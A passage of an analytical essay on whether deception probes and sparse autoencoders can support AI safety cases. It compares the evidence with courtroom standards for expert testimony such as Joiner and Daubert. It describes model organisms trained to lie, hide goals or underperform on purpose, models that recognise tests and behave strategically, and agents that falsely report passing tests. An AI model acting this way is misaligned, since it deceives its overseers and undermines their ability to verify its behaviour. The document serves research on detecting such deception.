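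The drop has more than one cause. When the researchers prompted ordinary models to keep the same gender secrets, Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, so those two apparently fail on this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect. Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, meaning it ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold set on everyday instructions was almost useless.

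Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on seven of these organisms and one of their own. They asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it did not have, so some of its denials were lies and others were true. With the reasoning removed, their most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. In another test, two organisms denied the same goal, but only one was lying. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

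Each design makes up for the other's weakness. The probe might be reacting to the questions when one organism denies different goals, or to some other difference between the models when two organisms give the same denial. Good results on both are harder to explain unless the probe detects something related to lying. Part of the improvement over the earlier study may come from using AUROC, which needs no threshold, but 0.908 is also well above the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues found for their best probes.

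However, the organisms' own answers did just as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully, then compared the probability it gave to admitting a lie with the probability it gave to denying one, which yielded a median AUROC of 0.913. The organisms were therefore not hiding their lies very well, and a probe's success on them is little evidence that it would work on a model that hides its lies better.

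The organism that underperformed at mathematics shows how hard it still is to label statements as lies. The probe scored an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked, and report that the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but Cooney and colleagues had found that such models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions, the strongest sign of belief in their study. Perhaps the model knows what it is doing while working on a mathematics problem but not when asked about it in general. The danger for a reviewer is that a developer could explain away any miss by saying that the model was not really lying.

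Cooney and colleagues recognise a deeper circularity. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies they can detect somehow, which leaves the rest untested.

### From one kind of lie to another

Even with labels everyone accepts, a probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another. The standard test is Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and three colleagues published in 2025. Al Zami and colleagues describe it as containing 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models produced in seven settings. Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance in most of the settings, at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

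*Beyond Liars' Bench* varied the probe, the layer and the training data to find the reason. For the main comparison, the researchers trained probes on fabrications as well as the usual examples, and tested them in four settings with Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. To estimate a ceiling, they trained another probe on half of each test setting and scored it on the other half. The figures are AUROCs, and the last column gives the ceiling at the two layers.

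| What the model lies about | Ordinary probe, early layer | Ordinary probe, later layer | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user of something false | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
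| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The ceiling probe read the model's state after a follow-up question about deception, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the last column suggests that the model's state usually contains information separating lies from honest answers, and that the ordinary probe used the wrong direction to detect it. In the bottom row, the ordinary probe did worse than chance, ranking honest answers above lies. Reversing its verdicts would give a score of about 0.87, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled lies of that kind.

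More complicated probes helped only in some cases, and features from a sparse autoencoder did about as well as ordinary activations. Mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in the training data did not help either, since the full mixture was never the best choice. By contrast, the probes built by Hollinsworth and colleagues kept improving on simulated agent tasks as they added data from 28 varied sources. Scale may explain the difference, since *Beyond Liars' Bench* used 1,000 supplementary examples and Hollinsworth and colleagues used about 153,000.

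Matching the probe to the type of lie also improves detection. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 23 pairs of instructions, most for a particular type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That last figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of the gain remains when someone specifies the type of deception in advance. On nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on the dataset itself scored at least 0.993, so a developer's near-perfect score may only mean that the training and test lies were similar.

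Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid training on any particular set of lies by using the direction between deceptive and honest characters. At the middle layer, this transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset for three of the four models, but it failed on Qwen. When they set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught as many as half of the lies on any model.

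Other results are more encouraging. Cooney and colleagues ran their four detectors on 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four detected prompted lies better in more capable models. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on lies outside the training data. In one test, they kept only exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that pointed to a different answer. On most of the models, their most flexible probe detected almost perfectly whether the model had abandoned the answer it believed, although the model's own answers about this were again usually just as accurate.

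Perhaps the most realistic test concerned censorship. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive subjects, and no researcher trained them to do so for an experiment. All four probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that a judge model had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes the task easier. The judge rated whether the answers were false, but a model might believe some of the false ones. Even so, these answers are much closer to lies found in real use than a false statement about the blue whale is.

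### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness creates a gap between laboratory and real use that fMRI lie detection does not have. A model may recognise a test before release and then be used by people who are not testing it, whereas a person in an MRI scanner knows that a test is under way in both the laboratory and a criminal case.

Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the MASK prompts, which researchers use to study deception, and asked whether each was likely to appear in real use. The larger and newer models rated most of them unrealistic, and much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Because asking about realism may itself arouse suspicion, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's author. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

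Anthropic has also found evaluation awareness in the audits of its own models discussed earlier, and Cooney and colleagues note that researchers have seen leading models behave strategically during evaluations. If a model behaves honestly because it recognises the test, a probe may be right to flag nothing, but the developer has still learned little about how the model will behave after release. That could be true of all 500 transcripts in the developer's safety case.

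A model that recognizes it is being tested could also make a probe's measured sensitivity too high. Cooney and colleagues describe how a model could lie conspicuously when it suspects that researchers are evaluating a lie detector, and save subtler lies for later. They know of no study of this behavior in lie detection, and none of their own tests put models under pressure to evade the detectors.

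### How much fuller testing can achieve

A defender of probes can reply that AI researchers have advantages Laken never had. They can put the same question to a model many times, without fatigue or memory of earlier attempts, and record every activation exactly. They can plant a secret in a model, while the ethics of human research would hardly allow planting one as grave as a serious crime in a person. They also have controls with no equivalent in people. Al Zami and colleagues, for example, had a model without the secret read the transcripts of a model trained to keep one. If a detector also picks out the lies in the model without the secret, it is responding to the text and not to the liar's internal state.

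These advantages have already exposed errors that would have gone unnoticed in a brain study. But they mostly improve the measurement, and the weakest part of the evidence is the label. Repeating the Qwen prompt a thousand times would show very precisely that Gemini claims to be Qwen, but not whether it believes this. Planted secrets have a similar limit. Cooney and colleagues made their organisms by having a model imitate its own behaviour under a prompt, and they acknowledge that lies which arise in ordinary training may look different inside the model. Both of their base models also belong to the same family.

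They think lie detectors are far from being able to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal", but they find it plausible that a detector could be one useful tool among several in an audit. The developer's safety case depends on something close to the stronger use, since it presents the probe as evidence that the model does not deceive.

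The developer could support a narrower claim with evidence from real use. When an agent runs a test that fails and reports that it passed, the record of its actions shows that the report was false and that the model had access to the failing result. A developer could collect such cases after release, along with honest reports on similar work, and count how many of each the probe flags. This would meet Moriarty's requirement, but only for false reports about the agent's own work. Someone reading the full transcript could catch these reports without a probe, so the probe would mainly save time and money. The developer would still have only model organisms as evidence that the probe detects hidden goals that leave no trace in the transcript.

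## From one model to another: the analytical gap

Much of the evidence about deception probes comes from open models such as Llama and Gemma, because anyone can download them and record their activations. A safety case usually concerns a newer or larger model, or one that its developer has trained further. Whoever makes the safety case must then argue that the results from the tested model apply to the other one. The leading American case on how far an expert may extrapolate is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), in which experts relied partly on studies of infant mice to argue that chemical exposure had contributed to an electrician's lung cancer.

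### The electrician and the mice

Robert Joiner began work in 1973 as an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia. He often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers, and it sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained PCBs, hazardous chemicals that Congress had largely banned in 1978. Joiner developed small-cell lung cancer in 1991. He had smoked for about eight years, and his family had a history of lung cancer. He sued the manufacturers, arguing that PCBs had "promoted" his cancer and that without them it would have appeared many years later, if at all.

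Joiner's experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected massive, concentrated doses of PCBs into the stomachs or abdomens of infant mice, which then developed cancer. Joiner was an adult with far lower exposure and a different type of tumour. No study had shown the effect in adult mice, and one expert admitted that none had shown it in any other species. Joiner's side never explained why the results should apply to him. The question was whether these studies supported these experts' opinions, but his side argued as if it were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion.

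The experts also cited four studies of people. At an Italian capacitor plant, lung cancer deaths were higher than expected, but the researchers saw no grounds for linking them to exposure at the plant. An increase at a Monsanto PCB plant was not statistically significant. Norwegian cable workers did show a significant increase, but they had worked with a mineral oil, and the study never mentioned PCBs. A group in Japan who had taken in PCBs also showed a significant increase, but they had eaten toxic rice oil as well.

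The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony and ruled for the companies. An appeals court applied an especially strict standard of review and reversed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard and held that appeals courts may ask only whether the trial judge abused their discretion, the test the Sixth Circuit later used in *Semrau*. Eight of the nine justices also found no abuse in Joiner's case. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that judges need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's bare say-so. He added that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

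This blurred *Daubert*'s distinction between methodology and conclusions. *Daubert* told judges to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate", and Joiner argued that the trial judge had simply disagreed with his experts' conclusions. Rehnquist replied that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another". Reviewing published studies is a sound method, but a judge can't tell whether an expert applied it soundly without asking whether the studies support the conclusion. As the National Academies explain, when a reliable method leads to an outlying conclusion, the judge may fairly suspect that the expert misapplied the method. The risk is that a judge who merely dislikes a conclusion can claim there is a gap between it and the evidence.

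Justice Stevens dissented on this point. He considered method and conclusion as distinct as means and ends, and he objected that the trial judge had rejected the studies one by one when the experts had weighed them together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks. He thought the Italian and Monsanto results, combined with other studies, could reasonably support an inference that PCBs promote lung cancer. His objection has some force, because several weak results about the right chemical can together be strong evidence. But strong results about a different exposure don't become relevant because there are many of them. The same problem arises when probes are moved between models, because much of the evidence concerns properties other than deception.

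### Three inferences between models

A base model has only been trained to predict text. Developers make an assistant by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. An argument that applies findings about one model to another can take at least three forms.

| Inference | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| From a small open model to a frontier model | Some map between the two models' activations matches how they represent lying, and the frontier model has no way of lying that the small one lacks. |
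| From a base model to its fine-tuned version | Fine-tuning left the probe's direction usable and did not teach the model a new way of lying. |
| From one checkpoint to the next | The activations have moved too little since the last test to change the probe's error rates much. |

A developer who answers doubts about any of these by saying that probes are known to transfer makes the same mistake as Joiner, because the reviewer needs to know whether this particular probe transfers, not just that some do.

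### The case for shared representations

A probe copied directly from one model to an unrelated one should fail, because the coordinates of an activation are arbitrary. Rotating a layer's activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer would leave the model's text unchanged. The hundredth number in one model's activation therefore has no particular relation to the hundredth in another's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) confirmed this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have activations of the same length, and found that ordinary probes moved between them did no better than chance.

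But two models could still arrange concepts in the same shape. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data. If the hypothesis is right, a probe built for one model would need only a translation between coordinate systems to work on another.

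Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, provide evidence that different models represent words similarly. For each of several thousand words, they computed the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a single rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated directions had 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. A rotation cannot stretch or skew anything, so the models must arrange these words in nearly the same shape. The method also worked between text and images. A direction from a Llama model trained only on text made a vision model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog.

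On a scale where unrelated models score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1, this similarity averaged 0.78 in the later layers of pairs of models from different families. It rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off among models of up to 32 billion, so a developer cannot assume that models keep converging as they grow to frontier size. The test also used common words, and the concept of lying is harder to match than "elephant" because it depends on how a statement relates to what the model believes.

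### Moving probes, steering directions and features

Bakker and Louizos translated between models without fitting a map. They ran the same few hundred example texts, called anchors, through every model and described each new text by its angles to the anchors:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

The angles do not depend on the coordinate system, so a probe trained on them in one model can run on another. The table compares the AUROC of each model's own probe with that of a probe trained on a different model.

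| What the probe predicts | Own probe | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to an exam question (MMLU) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The correct answer to a question that invites common errors (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Whether the model's maths solution will be right | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| The same, for GPT-OSS-20B | 0.79 | 0.52 |

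The last row is the most important for a reviewer. GPT-OSS contained the information, but the transferred probe performed close to chance, even though the same approach had worked on four other models. The researchers suggest its different architecture may be the cause, but they could not confirm this. Losses were also larger when they measured sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate.

A difference in size alone was less of an obstacle. On the exam questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. This is encouraging for anyone limited to small models. However, the label here appears to have been the correct answer, which is the same for both models. A label for lying could differ between them, because the same false statement can be a lie from one model and an honest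 mistake from another.

Other researchers fit an explicit map. Suppose ordinary text run through models A and B shows that h_A ≈ M·h_B + c. A probe trained on A then becomes a probe for B:

w·h_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, mapped truthfulness and sentiment probes between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Steering directions, which need a map in the opposite direction, kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria. Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was almost never the best for changing it. A developer therefore cannot show that an intervention carries over to another model just by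 showing that a probe does.

A steering direction can nevertheless work across a wide range of model sizes within one family. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reduced expressions of doubt in every larger version tested, up to 235 billion, once the researchers had tuned its strength for each. A natural language autoencoder trained on the small model transferred less well, and its rebuilt activations captured 33% to 39% of the variation in larger models, compared with 63% in the original. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also reports that steering directions transfer successfully between two models if their output vocabularies have a similar geometry.

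Sparse autoencoder features have a mixed record of transferring between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes built on such features from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on computer code and language identification. Retraining them on the same features fixed this, so the features were still usable in the larger model but the probes' original weights were wrong for them.

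Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models. Across 31 models, the rank correlations between capability and detector accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But the researchers trained new probes on every model. The trend therefore suggests that a developer could build a good probe for prompted lies on a more capable model, but it is not evidence about whether an existing probe would work on a frontier model.

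### Fine-tuning and later checkpoints

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so a probe may work on it without translation. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. Tsatsos then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

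However, sensitivity can fall sharply while AUROC barely changes. In a simple model with two equally spread, bell-shaped groups of scores, rotating the direction by θ multiplies the distance between the groups by cos θ, which is 0.87 at 30°. The developer's deception probe, with its 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, would have an AUROC of 0.997 in this model. After a 30° rotation, the AUROC would still be 0.992, but sensitivity at the same specificity would fall to 62%. If the reviewer starts from a 10% chance of deception, the chance that an unflagged transcript is deceptive would rise from about 2% to 4%. Tsatsos's probes lost less than this formula predicts, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores. But at an unchanged threshold, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests they flagged rose from 29% to 42% on the base models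 to 38% to 68% on the models trained on written reasoning.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports less reassuring results from a larger test, which covered four kinds of probe on two models, with 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases and made about one probe in seven unusable, with an AUROC below 0.70. Sensitivity fell more than AUROC. Across all updates, the median probe for harmful requests lost 0.024 in AUROC but ten percentage points of sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate.

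The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, and Duan's XSTest probe was the most stable of the four, with large drops in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for probes that detect private information. Because how well a probe holds up depends so much on what it detects, a reviewer can't infer from either study how a deception probe would do.

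Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had moved rather than disappeared. A map fitted on unlabelled text repaired all 111 damaged cases Duan tried it on. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a generous standard, but the privacy probes returned to roughly their original scores.

Probes can also go out of date during a single training run. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and that a map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone undid only about half of the change. Some types of probe last better than others. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), which predicts a model's task performance rather than its honesty, one type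 held an AUROC of about 0.75 from an early checkpoint to the last, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, had barely changed some open models, so those models could not be used to test whether a probe survives change.

An outdated probe can fail silently. If its scores for lies drift below the threshold, it will flag nothing, just as it would if the model had stopped lying.

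### Closing the gap in the safety case

Suppose the developer validated its deception probe on last year's model, and the 500 unflagged transcripts come from a successor made by further training. These measurements would connect the two:

1. Have the successor answer the test questions itself, both truthfully and under instructions to lie, and run the old probe unchanged. Report sensitivity and specificity at the old threshold. Replaying the old model's answers would show only how the successor processes another model's lies.
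2. Train a second probe on the successor for comparison. If it succeeds where the old one fails, the direction has probably moved. If both fail, a linear probe may be the wrong tool for this model.
3. If the direction has moved, fit a map between the models on unlabelled text and test the old probe again. As a control, fit another map with the texts mismatched, which should fail.
4. Set the threshold on honest transcripts of the successor writing code and handling email, and count false alarms on a separate set.
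5. Train copies of both models to keep the same secret, and compare how often the old probe catches their denials.
6. Repeat on the successor any intervention that the safety case relies on.
7. Run the first test on earlier pairs of the developer's models, to learn how often its probes survive its own kind of training.

The samples must be large enough to reveal a decline. If the true sensitivity is 80%, a test on 100 independent lies will usually give a result between 72% and 88%, so it could easily miss a fall to 75%. With 1,000 lies, the range narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5%. A successor trained from scratch needs the map from the start, because its coordinates are unrelated to the old model's.

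### When a retrained probe is a new instrument

A developer may prefer to retrain the probe on the successor and cite the old validation. How much of that validation still applies depends on what the developer changed.

| Change to the probe | What carries over | What needs measuring again |
|---|---|---|
| None | The direction and threshold | Sensitivity and specificity on the successor |
| A new threshold | The direction | Both error rates, on data not used to set the threshold |
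| A map between the models | The original choice of direction | Both error rates, and whether a map fitted on ordinary text also works for lies |
| Retraining on labelled lies | The training recipe | Everything, including what the new direction stands for and whether the model uses it |

A probe retrained on labelled lies is a new instrument built by the old method. Retraining fits the probe to whatever separates lies from honest answers in the successor's activations, which may be a different cue from the one the old probe used. A map also changes the probe's weights, from w to Mᵀw, but new weights alone do not make a new instrument. A map fitted on unlabelled text can be inaccurate, but it is fitted without information about which statements are lies, so it cannot pick up a new shortcut for spotting them.

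The recipe's record on other models still has some value as evidence. Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the training instructions explained 71.0% of the variation in probe performance on Llama 3.3 70B, almost the same share as on the much smaller Gemma model, so some lessons about building probes carry over. A developer could also argue that a recipe that has produced good probes on many models will probably do so on the next. But even 31 successes on 31 independent models would leave a failure rate of up to 9% plausible, and models that share a family or training data are not independent.

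## Operating standards for probes and sparse autoencoders

A developer that retrains its probe for each new model also chooses the settings again, and those choices can change the result. They fall under the Daubert factor on "the existence and maintenance of standards controlling the technique's operation". A method needs a written procedure, and the analyst has to follow it. In *Semrau*, Magistrate Judge Pham of the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, citing an earlier polygraph case, explained that without standards a court "cannot adequately evaluate the reliability of a particular lie detection examination". A method's track record comes from tests done properly, so if nobody has defined a proper test, nobody can tell whether that record applies to the test in question.

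A written standard helps even when an analyst departs from it. *Imwinkelried Materials*, a set of notes on expert evidence, describes *United States v. Gissantaner*, a dispute over a DNA test. The test's stated limits were a minimum sample size, at most three contributors, and at least 20% of the DNA from the minor contributor. The sample was too small, may have had four contributors, and had only 7% from the minor one. The trial judge excluded the result, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2021. Both courts could see how far the test had departed from its limits, which a reviewer who receives only a probe score cannot do.

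### The settings behind a probe score

An analyst who builds a deception probe chooses the training statements, the layer, and the tokens to read. They also decide how to combine the token scores into one score for the reply, how strongly to regularise the probe (penalise large weights so that it fits its training data less closely), and where to set the threshold. Some of these choices matter a great deal, such as the wording of the training instructions for Natarajan and colleagues' probes and the threshold for Apollo's.

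The method used to pool a probe's token scores into one score per reply can change which reply looks more deceptive. Suppose a 200-token reply contains a five-token lie, and the probe scores each of those tokens 0.9 and the rest 0.1. An honest reply of the same length has one token at 0.95 and the rest at 0.1. If the analyst takes the highest token score, the honest reply looks more deceptive, at 0.95 against 0.90, but if the analyst takes the average, the reply containing the lie does, at 0.120 against 0.104.

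*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these effects for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It trained each method on the same 144 examples per concept and tested how well the method detected the concept in new text from the activations of two Gemma models. Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it gave a direction with a mean AUROC of 0.942. Taking the direction along which the positive examples varied most gave 0.652. An expert would expect the second method to do worse, since it ignores the negative examples. But both methods produce "a linear direction for the concept", so if a safety case used only that phrase, readers could not tell which method the developer had used.

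The choice of layer made little difference to Natarajan and colleagues' probes, but it can matter more for other methods. In the larger Gemma model, a method that Wu and colleagues designed for both detection and steering had the best score at layer 20 (0.966) but scored 0.869 at layer 31, well below an ordinary linear probe (0.942).

Even careful researchers can leave a setting unclear. Wu and colleagues say in one part of their paper that they pool token scores by taking the highest, and in another that they take the average. Anyone repeating the work would have to check the code or guess which they used.

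### Dictionary size, splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder's settings affect which features it contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. The larger dictionaries had entries for information that the smaller ones missed, along with finer versions of entries the smaller ones had. Some entries were combinations, such as one for "Einstein" that broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers call the choice of size "subjective" and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand. A developer who finds no deception feature may therefore have used too small a dictionary.

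In feature splitting, a general entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, can split into entries for its digits and its letters. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies of this kind, so the split is poor evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

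Splitting is mostly harmless if the analyst finds all the pieces. Feature absorption is more dangerous because it leaves a gap that is hard to see. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which identified and named the problem, describes an entry that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the word "short". A separate entry for "short" activated instead, and it carried the information that the word starts with S. When the researchers removed the part of that entry pointing in the "starts with S" direction, the rest had little effect on the model's spelling.

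The sparsity penalty causes this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles, and let the activation for "short" be h = s + t. A dictionary with separate entries for s and t reconstructs h with both active at 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary that replaces t with the combined entry (s + t)/√2 reconstructs h equally well with one entry active at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training lowers the total loss, so it moves towards the combined entry. The "starts with S" entry must then stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice.

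Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They warn that this matters to anyone relying on a feature to track all deceptive behaviour. For example, a narrow feature for false reports about software tests could absorb part of a general deception feature. The general feature would then be inactive on transcripts containing those false reports, which may be the ones that most concern the reviewer, while the passages that activate it most strongly would still look like deception.

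Adjusting the sparsity does not remove the problem. In the same study, first-letter features tended to miss many cases when few dictionary entries were active at once, and to give more false alarms when many were. Nobody knows the right number of active entries for a real language model, but *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial data in which an average of 11 true features were active at once. An autoencoder set to 11 active entries recovered all the true features. One set to 18 still learned many of them correctly, but one set to 5 got every entry at least partly wrong.

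### The same data with a different seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. The seed is arbitrary, so a finding about the model should not depend on it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and matched each feature in one run with its closest counterpart in another. Two runs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two runs with about 33,000 entries on the much smaller Pythia-160m shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in none of the others.

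Many of the unshared features had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest counterpart in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in its large public collection, Gemma Scope. Agreement between those autoencoders is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

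Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, with ReLU, the basic design, and JumpReLU, which learns a minimum activation for each feature.

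| Design | Entries active at once | Variation captured | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The ReLU features were the most stable but captured less of the variation in the activations. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

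These results are less alarming than the 30% figure, though the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ. Removing the unstable features also damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, the unstable features covered roughly the same region of activation space in each run. A claim about the whole dictionary may therefore still hold when the seed changes, even if a claim about one named feature does not.

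Retraining with new seeds also exposes an error that label scores don't reveal. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable features, although the labels could still score well.

The last choice is which feature to give a particular label. In *AxBench*, features chosen by their published labels detected the matching concepts with an AUROC of 0.695. Using labelled examples to pick the best feature from the same autoencoders raised the AUROC to 0.917 without any retraining, but a simple classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

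### Many attempts and one report

With this many settings, an analyst who keeps trying will eventually get a good result by luck. Suppose a worthless probe has a 5% chance of passing a test. If an analyst tries 20 independent settings, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Neighbouring layers and similar training sets give related results, so the chance that at least one of 20 real settings passes by luck will usually be between 5% and 64%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of settings tried. With 20 settings, each must then pass at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. In the comparison with random networks described earlier, about twenty networks were enough for one probe, but a developer who tried 20 settings would need 399.

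Luck can also inflate the score of a probe that works. Suppose 20 probes each have a true sensitivity of 80%, and the developer tests each on its own sample of 100 lies. The best score will typically be about 87%. If the developer reports only that score, readers will overestimate the probe's sensitivity.

The developer in the safety case wants the probe to flag nothing, so it is also tempted to search for a setting that leaves all 500 transcripts unflagged. It might well find one, because if 20 probes each have an independent 80% chance of catching a particular lie, the chance that at least one misses it is about 99%.

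Laken's third scan of Semrau raised the same difficulty, since he ran it after an unwelcome result. But Laken reported the scan he set aside, and each scan took a morning or an evening. An analyst can test thousands of probe settings overnight, and nobody outside the team would know about the ones that failed. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and reported how much they varied, which is good practice. The best probe would have looked like a strong result if they had published it alone.

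### SAEBench and AxBench

Researchers have begun to build shared tests. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures, including how well single entries match known concepts, how much absorption occurs, and whether removing one concept leaves others intact. Most earlier work had judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild activations at a given sparsity, but this measure proved an unreliable guide. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts in nested dictionaries, did slightly worse on it but were much better at keeping concepts separate.

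Larger dictionaries rebuilt activations better and had entries that were easier to label, but in most designs they also had more absorption. No sparsity setting was best for everything. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the measures cannot meaningfully be combined into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. They recommend training each new design at several sparsity levels and comparing it with similar baselines. This is close to an operating standard, but it applies to people who develop autoencoders, not to those who use one to vouch for a particular model.

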